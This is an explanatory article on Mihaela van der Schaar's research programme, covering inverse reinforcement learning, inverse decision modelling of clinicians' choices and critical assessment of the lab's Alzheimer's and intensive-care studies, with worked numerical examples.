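# Mihaela van der Schaar on inverse reinforcement learning, human decisions and AI alignment

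## Who van der Schaar is and what she argues for

Mihaela van der Schaar is a machine learning researcher who works mostly on medicine. She holds the John Humphrey Plummer chair in machine learning, AI and medicine at the University of Cambridge, where she also directs the Cambridge Centre for AI in Medicine and leads the van der Schaar Lab. In June 2026 the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research institute in London, made her its Chief AI Scientist. According to the institute's *Mihaela van der Schaar appointed Crick Chief AI Scientist* (2026), she holds the post alongside her Cambridge work, and her job is to find out what AI can add to forming hypotheses, designing experiments and uncovering the mechanisms of disease.

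Van der Schaar works on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. This connects her work to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. She and her colleagues first used the technique to study doctors, and since 2024 her lab has also used it to train language models on example answers. A programme she calls quantitative epistemology underlies the medical work. It uses machine learning and observational data to study how people acquire knowledge and make decisions, and then to help them do both better.

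### The basic terms, in one medical example

In *Quantitative Epistemology*, a 2021 keynote, van der Schaar uses the example of a doctor who suspects Alzheimer's disease and must decide whether to order an MRI scan. Scans are informative but costly. The patient is in one of three states (normal, mildly impaired or demented), and the doctor cannot observe the state directly. She has the results of cognitive tests and, if she orders it, the scan.

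Her *belief* is the set of probabilities she assigns to the three states, perhaps 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and each new result shifts it. Her *policy* gives the probability that she takes each action in each situation, here that she orders a scan given what she knows so far. A *reward function* scores outcomes or actions by how good they are for the decision-maker.

An invented example shows how the three fit together. A correct diagnosis scores 10 points, a wrong one scores −30, and a scan deducts 2. A doctor who is 80 per cent sure of her diagnosis expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points if she commits to it now. If a scan would on average leave her 95 per cent sure, she expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 − 2 = 6 points from ordering it, so she should. If she is already 97 per cent sure, she expects 8.8 points without a scan. Even a perfect scan would give her only 10 − 2 = 8, so she should not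 order one.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), an algorithm is given a reward, such as this scoring scheme, and searches for the policy that earns as much reward as possible over time, usually across a series of visits.

The opposite direction starts from hospital records, in which each sequence of test results and orders is a *demonstration*. *Behaviour cloning* treats the records as an ordinary prediction problem, such as predicting from a patient's history whether the doctor ordered a scan. A good clone reproduces the doctor's habits but doesn't explain their purpose. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) searches for the reward function that would explain the recorded orders.

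The search can have more than one answer. Suppose a doctor orders scans even when the records suggest she should be 97 per cent sure. She may dread a wrong diagnosis more than the scoring scheme assumed. If the penalty for one is −100, committing to a diagnosis now is worth 6.7 points, and ordering a perfect scan first is worth 8. Or she may share the original scoring but be less sure than the records suggest. The orders alone do not show which explanation is right, and van der Schaar's group has devoted much of its technical work to trying to distinguish such explanations.

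Many of these methods also need a measure of how far a model's behaviour is from the doctor's. A common choice is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For two distributions P and Q over the same actions, it is the sum, over every action a, of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)). It is zero when P and Q are the same, and swapping them usually changes the result. If the doctor scans 80 per cent of patients of a certain kind and the model scans 99 per cent, the divergence is 0.43 (with natural logarithms) when P is the doctor's distribution and 0.18 when P is the model's. The first figure is larger because the doctor sends 20 per cent of these patients home unscanned, while the model gives that action a probability of only 1 per cent. When van der Schaar describes imitation by distribution matching in her slides, she puts the demonstrated behaviour first, so the divergence heavily penalises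 a model for ruling out actions that the doctor takes.

### The case for quantitative epistemology

Van der Schaar set out her programme in a series of talks in 2021. She complains that researchers in machine learning for medicine have mostly tried to replace doctors or guide them, without trying to understand them.

Her slides illustrate this by following a breast cancer patient from screening to follow-up. Under what she calls the standard agenda, a system produces an output at every stage: it recommends early screening; describes the tumour as stage 1, one centimetre across, with two positive nodes; puts her chance of surviving ten years at 90 per cent; predicts that chemotherapy would add little; and recommends a mammogram every six months. No human decides anything. Standard decision support gives the same predictions to a doctor, who makes the decisions, but the system still has no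 model of the person reading its output. That gap can remain even when the two cooperate. MAMMO, a mammography system that van der Schaar built with Trent Kyono in 2019, usefully divides the labour between radiologist and classifier: both can read the scans, or the classifier can triage them so that the pair works as a single reader.

Van der Schaar starts from the fact that people decide imperfectly, because they have cognitive biases and because their rationality is bounded, meaning that they have limited information and limited ability to process it. Anyone who wants to help them needs to know which imperfections affect their decisions and how large they are. She argues that existing tools do not provide this. Methods that compute ideal behaviour ignore how people actually behave, and methods that start from people's behaviour concentrate on imitating it. She concludes that the field needs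 models that describe real decisions relative to an ideal, and her lab's framework, inverse decision modelling, is meant to provide them.

The abstract of her July talk, in the van der Schaar Lab's *ICML 2021 IMLH workshop keynote* (2021), lists what such models should capture: how people acquire and attend to new information, how their beliefs might be represented, how they turn knowledge into action, and how they update that knowledge. She hopes to detect faults such as selective attention and poor retention of past experience, as well as the familiar biases. A support system built on these models would give doctors information relevant to the action they are about to take, along with the alternatives and what would probably have happened under each. IRL alone can offer much less than this, because a reward function describes what doctors want, and most of the items on the list concern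 what they know and how they came to know it.

Van der Schaar gave a plainer version to British MPs on 8 March 2023. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), she called "quantitative epistemology" an "unhelpful phrase" that she had coined, and explained it using organ transplants. Doctors historically gave far fewer transplants to women, whom they considered too weak, and the bias took decades to disappear. She said some variation between doctors is desirable because patients differ, but some of it reflects wrong judgements. Records of past decisions contain both the expertise and the prejudice, and she thinks separating them takes careful modelling and a diverse group of human experts.

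She said the software would show the doctor related cases, from the doctor's own hospital and from abroad, rather than announce that the doctor is biased. Someone who has treated few patients of a certain kind could then draw on the experience of those who have treated many. The doctor would make the final decision together with the patient.

### Two feedback cycles

In the 2021 slides the partnership between doctor and machine runs on two timescales.

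The short cycle runs during everyday work. The machine uses the doctor's decisions as implicit feedback about how she thinks and builds a model of her behaviour from them. It then shows her the model, with an explanation she can follow and a note of possible biases or inconsistencies. She can correct the model, clarify what she meant or rate the machine's output, and this explicit feedback improves the next round. In the MRI example, the software might report that she orders fewer scans for one group of patients than for others with similar test results. She might reply that those patients had pacemakers, a fact missing from the data, or she might have no explanation and reconsider her decisions.

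The long cycle is closer to ordinary science. Machine learning turns the behaviour of many doctors into models of how they decide. Researchers draw hypotheses from the models, test them and work them into a theory of human decision-making, which leads to advice such as a revised clinical guideline. Doctors who follow the advice behave differently, and researchers study the new behaviour in the next round. Van der Schaar adds that a better theory of human decisions could also inspire new machine learning methods. She compares this to reinforcement learning, which did borrow from the psychology of animal learning.

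Andreas Bedorf, a colleague at the van der Schaar Lab, describes the same exchange in the lab's *Forging Human-Machine Partnerships*. Explainable AI already tries to make models understandable to people. Bedorf wants to "close the loop" by pairing it with methods that let models learn about people.

In 2021 most of this was a plan. The slides illustrate the long cycle with records of Alzheimer's patients, in which doctors appear to have been unduly pessimistic about some groups when deciding on scans. The example stops at a hypothesis, before the later steps of establishing why the doctors behaved this way, rewriting the advice and checking that patients do better. The short cycle appears only as a diagram.

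### Reality-centric AI

By the time she spoke to MPs, van der Schaar had made these ideas part of a broader criticism of her field. In the van der Schaar Lab's *The case for Reality-centric AI*, she and Andrew Rashbass, a former chief executive of The Economist Group, divide AI research into two kinds. "Petri-dish AI" works on problems that are hard to solve but easy to state, such as Go or protein folding. "Reality-centric AI" starts from settings like hospitals, schools and markets, where the data are poor, the rules change, and the people involved want different things. They think petri-dish AI gets too much of the money.

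Their agenda has eight "pillars", and most of them concern engineering: choosing how to represent a problem, coping with bad data, deciding which data are worth acquiring, adapting after deployment, and working alongside other systems. Two of the others matter more for alignment. The sixth is that models in high-stakes fields must stay under human control and accountable to people, and its requirements include "alignment with human goals", uncertainty estimates and performance guarantees. The fifth concerns measures of success. The final score defines success in a game, but van der Schaar and Rashbass write that in a hospital nobody can define the valuation function in advance, and it may not be possible to learn the best outcome either. They do not discuss the difficulty this second claim raises for inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to learn a valuation function from behaviour.

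Delmiro Fernandez-Reyes, a professor of biomedical computing at University College London who gave evidence alongside her, objected to the division into camps. He told the MPs that protein folding is a complex and very uncertain problem that he would not call a Petri dish, and that methods developed for games are among the best tools for handling uncertainty. Van der Schaar replied that the NHS differs from Go because it is a messy system with humans in it, not because it is more difficult or uncertain. Her reply preserves the distinction but leaves open whether methods from one camp can work in the other, and on that question Fernandez-Reyes seems to have the stronger argument.

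In the essay, written before March 2023, van der Schaar and Rashbass call the machine learning models of the day "fatally brittle" in the real world. That claim is now dated. Her own lab now uses language models to draft scoring rules for clinics and to propose equations for biological mechanisms, and laboratory experiments have supported one of the relationships found that way.

### Regulation, risk and safety

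Van der Schaar made her most detailed public remarks on regulation in the same March 2023 session. She wanted developers to audit algorithms for minority groups and individuals as well as for the whole population. She also favoured rules to stop insurers from penalising people for their genetic risks, and she spoke from experience. Her mother and grandmother died young of breast cancer, and while living in the United States she had been terrified to take a test for the BRCA mutations. A member, quoting an earlier witness, suggested that worrying about bias would stop anything from getting done. She replied that ignoring it would get "a lot of very bad things done".

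Van der Schaar was "quite concerned" about the role of the American data company Palantir in the NHS. She asked for more competing suppliers, more openness about why particular companies win contracts, and public investment in open-source software that others could build on. Fernandez-Reyes thought open source was necessary but not sufficient, because code changes after release and regulators need tools to keep up with it. He pointed out that regulators see everything in a drug even though drugs aren't open source.

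When asked about the risks of AI in medical research, van der Schaar brought up artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. She said one danger of aiming for it is that "we forget about humans". She worried that designers would make the wrong abstractions about patients and their needs, but she did not say that such systems might escape human control.

Van der Schaar does not mention catastrophic risk from AI in her evidence to MPs, the 2021 keynote or the essay on Reality-centric AI. Her closest link to that debate is a workshop on AI safety that the Royal Society and the UK government held on 25 October 2023. The van der Schaar Lab's *Royal Society & UK Government workshop on AI safety* (2023) lists her as a speaker, with the title of her talk still to be decided. The workshop was to concentrate on short- and medium-term risks across the sciences.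 These sources do not show whether she is worried about catastrophic risk or dismisses it.

### Agents, and the place of the programme in 2026

The lab has kept the language of partnership, publishing an essay called *The case for Human AI Empowerment*, whose title echoes a line in the 2021 slides about partnering with humans "to empower them, not to replace them". But since 2025 it has turned its attention to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. At its open house on 21 October 2025, the van der Schaar Lab (2025) presented "Genies: Next-Generation Agents" as the new vision behind its latest research. Van der Schaar introduced the event by pairing agents with the Reality-centric agenda.

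Marika Niihori and van der Schaar describe two papers in this line in the van der Schaar Lab's *ICML 2026* (2026). One gives a language model new skills by adding specially trained tokens to its vocabulary, without changing the model's weights. The other concerns labour markets, a subject van der Schaar had already written about with Simpson Zhang and Tennison Liu in May 2025. It introduces AI-Work, a simulated gig economy in which language-model agents compete for jobs, build reputations and learn new skills. The abilities that help an agent succeed include long-horizon planning and awareness of competitors. AI-Work extends the earlier interest in decision-making to AI agents, and the simulated market has no human workers.

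A third paper in the same overview is closer to what most people in the field would call AI safety. It is about "least-privilege" language models, which expose only the capabilities a given request needs. The method makes other capabilities unavailable during that request by restricting the model's internal computation, whereas most controls act on the model's output.

Quantitative epistemology is a less prominent part of the van der Schaar Lab's work than it was in 2021. In August 2026 the lab's website still listed it as one of more than a dozen research pillars. In their May overview, Niihori and van der Schaar name five frontiers (medicine, bioscience, causality, Genies, and the evaluation and improvement of language models). They don't mention quantitative epistemology, though they say the five don't cover everything the lab does. The two medical papers in the overview aim to support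 decisions. One trains simulations of patients to rank treatments correctly, and the other has language models write compact checklists for clinics. As Niihori and van der Schaar describe them, neither paper involves a model of how the doctor thinks.

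## How inverse decision modelling compares a person with an ideal

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) is the lab's most general attempt to model how a doctor thinks. It addresses a limitation of IRL, which explains everything a person does with one reward function. If a doctor stops testing too early, someone using IRL would infer that she doesn't much mind being wrong, when she may mind a great deal but trust her tests too much. IRL assumes in advance how people's behaviour departs from the ideal, whereas inverse decision modelling estimates it. The investigator first states what the doctor ought to want, and the algorithm then estimates how her behaviour departs from that.

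### Planners and inverse planners

The framework treats behaviour as a probability distribution over histories. A history is a sequence of observations, such as test results, and actions, such as scan orders. A *planner*, written F, turns a set of parameters into behaviour. The parameters can include the reward function, the discount rate (how much less later rewards count), the doctor's beliefs about how the disease progresses and how accurate the tests are, and any biases.

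The planner contains a recognition policy, which turns observations into beliefs, and a decision policy, which turns beliefs into actions. Most earlier IRL work assumes that recognition is perfect, or that the person can see the true state and so has nothing to recognise. Jarrett and colleagues allow recognition to be biased, which accounts for much of what is new in their work.

An *inverse planner*, G, estimates a planner's parameters from recorded behaviour. The investigator divides the parameters into normative ones, which she fixes at the values she thinks right, and descriptive ones, which she leaves open. G then finds the descriptive values that bring the planner's output closest to the recorded behaviour. Putting those values back into the planner, F, gives the closest behaviour the model can produce, which Jarrett and colleagues call a projection.

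Fitting a straight line to a scatter of points works the same way. F draws a line from a slope and an intercept, and G finds the best slope, perhaps with the intercept fixed at zero. Applying G and then F gives the fitted line. If the points lie on a curve, the procedure still returns a slope, but it isn't very informative about them.

Ordinary IRL leaves only the reward open. Behaviour cloning also fits the framework, with the weights of a neural network as the open parameters. Jarrett and colleagues sort thirteen classes of earlier methods by which parameters each leaves open. The lab's other clinical models, such as INTERPOLE, leave different parameters open.

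### Three costs of thinking

The worked example is called *inverse bounded rational control*. Its planner is a doctor who pursues a reward but incurs penalties for processing information. These penalties arise in three places, and each is a KL divergence from some default.

*Decision complexity* measures how far her choice of actions departs from a default such as a clinical guideline. *Specification complexity* measures how far the picture of the world she reasons with departs from neutral knowledge of the disease and the tests. *Recognition complexity* measures how far each new belief departs from a default belief, or roughly how much surprise she has to absorb. She maximises

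expected reward − α × decision complexity − β × specification complexity − η × recognition complexity.

The best policy under these costs is a softmax. If z is her belief and a is an action, then

π(a | z) = π₀(a) × exp(Q(z, a)/α) / Z,

where π₀ is the default policy, Q(z, a) is the value of taking action a and carrying on as well as she can, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. When α is close to zero she always takes the best action. When α is very large she follows the default whatever the stakes. Jarrett and colleagues therefore call 1/α her *flexibility*.

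Her picture of the world follows the same formula. She considers several models of the disease and the tests, and multiplies the neutral weight of each by exp(K/β), where K is what the future is worth to her if that model is true. Her *optimism* is 1/β. If it is positive, she favours models in which she does well, and if it is negative, she is pessimistic and favours models in which she does badly. The closer it is to zero, the closer her weights are to neutral. Her *adaptivity*, 1/η, describes how freely her beliefs change. If it is small and positive, she will make an effort to avoid surprise.

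Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists derive the same softmax choice probabilities by assuming a perfectly rational person with reasons the observer cannot see. A doctor with low estimated flexibility might be careless about costs and benefits, or she might know things about her patients that are not recorded in the database.

### A simulated diagnosis

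Jarrett and colleagues first tried the method on simulated patients, half of whom have a disease. Each test deducts 1 point and is right 70 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy patients. After each result, the doctor can test again, or stop and call the patient diseased or healthy. A correct call earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 36. Each step of delay multiplies later rewards by 0.95.

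The doctor starts with a 50 per cent belief that the patient is ill. One positive test raises it to 70 per cent, a second to 84.5 and a third to 92.7. At belief p, the expected value of calling "diseased" is 10p − 36(1 − p), or 46p − 36. This is −3.8 points after one positive test, 2.9 after two and 6.6 after three.

After two positives, making the call already has a positive expected value, but another test is worth slightly more. The test comes back positive with probability 0.638, and she then makes a call worth 6.64. If it comes back negative, her belief returns to 70 per cent, where the best choice is to keep testing, which is worth 0.62. The test is therefore worth −1 + 0.95 × (0.638 × 6.64 + 0.362 × 0.62), or about 3.2 points. Testing is better only because she can continue after a negative result. If she had to make her call after this one extra test, testing would be worth only 1.7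 points, and she should stop after the two positives.

An ideal doctor therefore waits for the third positive, but her advantage over one who stops at two is less than 0.4 of a point. With a gap that small, a softmax doctor will often stop at two. If the two values are held fixed, she tests again 68 per cent of the time when α is 0.5 and 51 per cent when α is 10. Jarrett and colleagues simulated both levels of α and recovered them from the resulting behaviour.

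They then built two biased agents. One is optimistic (β = 1.25): it overrates the tests, so two positive results make it more confident than they should. The other is non-adaptive (η = 75): it reads the tests correctly but accepts less evidence before deciding. Both tend to stop testing after two positive results, so an observer would have trouble telling them apart.

IRL cannot distinguish the optimist from the non-adaptive agent either. It estimates the ratio of the penalty for a wrong call to the reward for a correct one at −2.70 ± 0.31 for the optimist and −2.60 ± 0.29 for the non-adaptive agent, when the true ratio for both is −3.60. This happens because, with the other numbers unchanged, a perfectly rational doctor stops after two positives for any penalty between about 11 and 32 points. IRL can adjust only the reward, so it describes both agents as caring too little about mistakes.

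Inverse bounded rational control does distinguish the two agents. After learning from 1,000 simulated histories, its estimates of β and η for the two agents fall in different regions. This is a real advantage over IRL, but the test favoured the new method. Jarrett and colleagues generated the behaviour with the same planner that they then fitted to it. They also gave the new method the true reward, while IRL wrongly assumed that the agents were perfectly rational.

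### The Alzheimer's scans

For a real case, Jarrett and colleagues used six-monthly records of 1,737 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American research study. They dropped cases without a cognitive test and ended each history at the first skipped visit. This left 1,626 patients, with a median of three consecutive visits each.

The decision being modelled is whether a doctor orders an MRI. She loses 1 point for each scan and gains 2.5 once she is more than 90 per cent certain of the patient's state, whichever state it is. The neutral picture of the disease comes from a model fitted to the same data.

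The table gives the four published values of β. To illustrate their scale, the last column shows how much weight a doctor would put on the better of two models of the world if neutral knowledge made them equally likely and the better one were worth one point more to her.

| Patients | β | Optimism (1/β) | Weight on the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 0.259 | 56.4% |
| With the ApoE4 risk gene | 601.74 | 0.0017 | 50.04% |
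| Women | 920.70 | 0.0011 | 50.03% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.0004 | 50.01% |

Jarrett and colleagues conclude that clinicians are "significantly less optimistic" about the three subgroups, which they say fits medical knowledge about who is at risk. In her 2021 slides, van der Schaar goes further and calls clinicians "overly pessimistic" when they diagnose patients at risk.

The estimates do not support the word "pessimistic". Pessimism requires a negative β, but the fitting procedure samples the logarithm of β, which exists only for positive values, so it could not have detected pessimism. Jarrett and colleagues also label β = 1,000 as neutral in their simulations. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that doctors were close to neutral about women, older patients and carriers of the gene. If there is a bias, it is towards optimism, and it appears only when all the patients are pooled.

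"Optimism" also has an unusual meaning here, because the reward is for certainty, not for good health. This doctor can find a model in which patients quickly and unmistakably develop dementia as attractive as one in which they clearly stay well. A lower score means that she expects certainty to come less easily, not that she expects a bad outcome, so the agreement with medical knowledge about risk is weak support.

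It is also unclear whether the subgroups differ from one another. Jarrett and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals for the four values, in the main text or the appendices, although their sampling method would yield them without extra work. This matters because behaviour hardly changes once β is large, so it is hard to tell 600 from 2,000 using the data. Their sampler takes random steps of about 0.1 on the log scale. If the posterior were flat over this range, the sampler would typically drift from 602 to 2,265 in fewer than 200 steps, and each run has 10,000. The paper also compares women, carriers and over-75s with "all patients", a group that includes them. It gives no values for the more natural comparison groups of men, non-carriers and younger patients.

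### Who decided on the scans?

More fundamentally, clinicians may not have ordered these scans at all. *Contextualizing biological heterogeneity in brain structural normativity assessments across the aging continuum*, which uses ADNI data, says the initiative's primary goal is to test whether serial MRI and other measures can be combined to track Alzheimer's disease. Such a study needs scans at planned times. *High pulse pressure is a risk factor for prodromal Alzheimer's disease* lists these as baseline and months 3, 6, 12, 18, 24, 36, 48 and 60.

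Healthy volunteers also had scans, which a doctor weighing the cost of a scan against her uncertainty would not order. *Baseline MRI Predictors of Conversion from MCI to Probable AD* uses 820 baseline scans, 229 of them from healthy controls. *Heritability and reliability of automatically segmented human hippocampal formation subregions* uses 163 healthy controls from ADNI's second phase, each scanned twice about three months apart.

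The study's schedule, rather than a clinician's judgement, therefore probably determined most of the scans. A missing scan might then reflect the phase of the study a patient joined, or a missed appointment. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of similar methods in travel research, explains that when a model leaves out something that shaped people's choices, such as a limit on what they could do, the estimated reward can include its influence. Here the missing factor would be the study's schedule, and the estimate of β would include its influence.

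Jarrett and colleagues checked that their model predicts the scans. On held-out patients it scored 0.77 for precision and recall, against 0.78 to 0.81 for the alternatives, and its probabilities were slightly better calibrated. But scans set by a timetable can be as predictable as scans chosen by a doctor, so the check could not have exposed this problem. The Alzheimer's study is best read as a demonstration that the method runs on real records, and it is poor evidence about how doctors think.

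### What behaviour cannot settle

Even if the records were perfect and every scan were a doctor's free choice, the problem of identifiability would remain. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is almost trivial, since one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed actions. For example, a doctor who wants correct diagnoses and pursues them sensibly behaves exactly like one who wants wrong diagnoses but always picks the actions least likely to produce them.

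Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help find the true one, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Degenerate explanations, such as a person who wants nothing and just acts, are among the simplest. They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a human being is more complicated than these. Watching a person in more situations can resolve much of the ordinary ambiguity about a rational person's reward, but it may not settle which explanation is true when the planner is also unknown.

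Jarrett and colleagues cite and accept this result, and they work around it by fixing the normative parameters. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend this kind of approach because they conclude that inference needs normative assumptions that observation cannot supply. Economists make similar assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that recovers the servers' beliefs about where to serve by assuming that they want to win the game.

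Jarrett and colleagues write that an investigator can certainly specify the average costs and benefits of right and wrong diagnoses. But in a later essay, van der Schaar and Rashbass argue that nobody in a hospital can define the valuation function in advance. If the essay is right, the investigator will often set the wrong reward.

In the simulated diagnosis, a perfectly rational doctor might set the penalty for a wrong call at 27 points, perhaps because a second opinion will catch some of her errors. She would then be right to stop after two positive results. An investigator who assumes the penalty is 36 can explain her early stopping only through α, β and η, so the method will tend to find a bias that she doesn't have. Inverse decision modelling can therefore mistake preferences for biases, which is the reverse of the error IRL makes.

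Later work on misspecified models is consistent with this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people do not decide as the model assumes, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be their actual reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls such inference "highly brittle" and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. A more cautious approach is to keep every explanation that fits the behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for an agent's whole model of the world, and asks which actions remain possible given what the observer cannot determine.

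### The "as-if" reply

Jarrett and colleagues anticipate much of this and say they make no factual claim about what happens in a clinician's head. Their parameters describe a doctor who behaves *as if* she had a certain degree of optimism or flexibility, relative to an ideal that the investigator has stated openly. On this view, the reward of 10 and the penalty of 36 are part of the standard the doctor is compared with, not assumptions about her, and another investigator may choose a different standard. The only requirement is that the fitted behaviour stay close to the real behaviour.

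This defence is fair for some purposes. A hospital with a set standard may want to know which doctors depart from it and by how much, and it can learn that without a theory of how they think.

This reply means the method can't claim to identify causes, although the case for using it depends on doing so. Jarrett and colleagues fault IRL for failing to distinguish "two distinct underlying reasons" for stopping early. The researchers had built those reasons into their simulation, but an as-if description of a real doctor cannot show that either is at work. The right remedy depends on the reason. A doctor who overrates her tests needs to learn how often they are wrong, but that lesson would not help one who reads them correctly and stops too soon.

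## Inferring doctors' goals, beliefs and changing priorities

Four of the lab's other models describe a doctor's behaviour without first assuming what she ought to want. In her 2021 slides, van der Schaar pairs each model with a question about the doctor: what reward she pursues, how she weighs the possible outcomes of each treatment, what she believes, and how her behaviour changes over time. All four models work from existing records, because nobody can let an algorithm try out treatments on patients.

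Researchers can test such models by simulating a doctor with chosen goals or beliefs and checking whether the method recovers them. If it does, the method works when people decide as the model assumes. Researchers can also check whether the fitted model predicts what real doctors did. Neither test establishes that the explanation is true of real doctors or useful to them. Establishing either requires evidence from outside the records, and the lab's papers contain much less of this than of the other two kinds of evidence.

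### The reward a doctor seems to pursue

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so a Bayesian keeps a distribution over rewards, which should be wide wherever the records contain little information. The older way to compute this distribution is to propose a reward, find the best policy for it, compare that policy with the records, and repeat thousands of times. With neural networks, each round takes minutes or longer. The researcher also has to know how patients respond to treatment, or be able to experiment.

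In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) avoid the repetition by training two networks together. Their method, AVRIL, needs only recorded sequences of patients' conditions and doctors' actions. One network takes a patient's state, s, and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. The other outputs Q(s, a), the long-run value of each action a, and a softmax turns these values into a policy.

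The two networks have to agree, because long-run values imply rewards. Suppose ventilating a patient today is worth 5 points in the long run, the doctor's action tomorrow is worth 4, and each day's delay multiplies later rewards by 0.9. Today's step must then contribute 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4 points. For each recorded step, AVRIL maximises

log π(a | s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ × log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)),

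where π is the policy, q is the reward distribution, γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example), and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The first term favours policies that predict the doctor's action, and on its own it would give behaviour cloning. The KL term keeps the rewards close to a prior centred on zero. The last term penalises implied rewards that are improbable under q, and λ sets how heavily.

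Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Each day, the doctor decides whether to ventilate the patient or, in a harder version, whether to ventilate, give antibiotics, do both or do neither. AVRIL had the best accuracy on held-out patients in both versions. Several other methods also predicted 87 or 88 per cent of the ventilator decisions, so AVRIL's main advantage is that it infers a reward as well as predicting decisions.

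The inferred reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose as blood oxygen fell below the intensive-care average. In a simpler linear version, blood pressure had the largest effect on the reward for a patient's state. Chan and van der Schaar also trained a new policy on the inferred reward alone, which did nearly as well as AVRIL's own policy. The reward therefore captures much of what drives the recorded decisions, though it is unlikely to surprise an intensive-care doctor.

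AVRIL's uncertainty estimates are more doubtful. On a toy grid where the true reward was known, its estimates were least certain for squares the demonstrator seldom visited, as they should be. But *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that AVRIL's distribution tracks the correct one poorly even on a simple grid. The distribution is also very sensitive to λ. It can collapse almost to a single value or revert to the prior, and the original paper gives no guidance on choosing λ. If this is right, the width of the distribution may reflect the choice of λ more than the doctor's records, which would remove much of the reason for using a Bayesian method. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL to language models.

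### How a doctor weighs the alternatives

A reward attached to a patient's state doesn't show what a doctor thought she was gaining or giving up by treating. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, define the reward as a weighted sum of the outcomes expected under each action. For a cancer patient with history h,

R(h, a) = w₁ × expected tumour volume + w₂ × expected side effects.

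A doctor who wants to reduce both tumour volume and side effects gives each a negative weight. In an invented example, treatment would leave tumour volume at 0.3 and side effects at 0.6, on scales from 0 to 1, while waiting would leave them at 0.6 and 0.2. A doctor with weights of −0.7 on tumour volume and −0.3 on side effects scores treatment at −0.39 and waiting at −0.48, so if she looks only one step ahead, she treats. With the weights swapped, the scores become −0.51 and −0.32, so she waits.

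The hospital's records contain only one of those two outcomes, so the method has to estimate the other. A standard prediction model can get this estimate badly wrong because doctors choose whom to treat. If they treat patients whose tumours have been growing, and those patients are also prone to severe side effects, the treatment will look more harmful than it is. Bica and colleagues use a network that summarises each patient's history in a form that reveals as little as possible about which treatment came next.

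The estimates rest on three assumptions. The outcome recorded after a treatment must be the one that treatment would produce (consistency). Every action must have some chance of being chosen in every situation (overlap). The records must include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome (no hidden confounders). The last assumption is hard to believe in intensive care, because doctors can see how ill a patient looks and may act on signs that aren't in the records.

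The algorithm starts with random weights and finds the best policy for them. It then compares the total predicted outcomes of that policy with those of the doctor's decisions, adjusts the weights to narrow the gap, and repeats. This step requires the counterfactual model too, since the trial policies treat patients differently than the doctor did.

In a simulation with 10,000 patient histories and true weights of −0.3 and −0.7, the method's estimates over ten runs were the closest to the true weights. A version with an ordinary prediction model found the right trade-off but varied much more between runs, and one that also ignored patients' histories failed. The method matched 81.8 per cent of the simulated doctor's decisions, compared with 77.8 per cent for the next best method.

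Bica and colleagues then studied 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Their method matched 83.4 per cent of the doctors' decisions, while competing methods matched between 70.1 and 77.5 per cent. Temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. The researchers say this agrees with clinical practice, because both are warning signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

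That agreement is weaker support than it looks. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a fever may care little about the temperature itself and treat it as evidence of an infection. In this model, temperature can matter only as an outcome she wants to change, so her use of it as evidence is likely to appear as a preference. The weights are again only an as-if description, and the antibiotic study can't show whether a variable's weight reflects a goal or the variable's value as evidence.

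### What a doctor believes and when she acts

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, drop the reward and model the beliefs directly. Their method, INTERPOLE, takes sequences of test results and actions and estimates how the doctor updates her beliefs and which beliefs lead to which actions. After action a and result z, her new belief that the patient is in state s′ is proportional to

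Σ over s of (old belief in s) × T(s′ | s, a) × O(z | a, s′).

T is how likely she thinks the patient is to move from s to s′, and O is how likely she thinks the result is in state s′. Both are her beliefs about the disease and the tests, and they may be wrong.

Each action has a point in the space of possible beliefs, and the doctor usually takes the action whose point is nearest to her current belief. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(−η × squared distance), so a larger η makes her choices more consistent. Suppose there are two states, ill and healthy, and the point for "scan" is an 80 per cent belief in illness, while the point for "don't scan" is 20 per cent. She is equally likely to choose either action when her belief is 50 per cent. If η is 10 and her belief is 60 per cent, she orders a scan 92 per cent of the time.

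One simulation shows why it matters whether the method uses the doctor's beliefs about a test or the test's true error rates. The test misses 40 per cent of sick patients, but the doctor thinks it misses only 20 per cent. She knows that it also gives false alarms for 40 per cent of healthy patients. She starts out thinking the patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and tends to declare the patient healthy after two negative results. By her figures, two negatives have a probability of 0.36 if the patient is healthy and 0.04 if the patient is sick, so she is 90 per cent sure the patient is healthy. If she used the true miss rate, she would be only 69 per cent sure.

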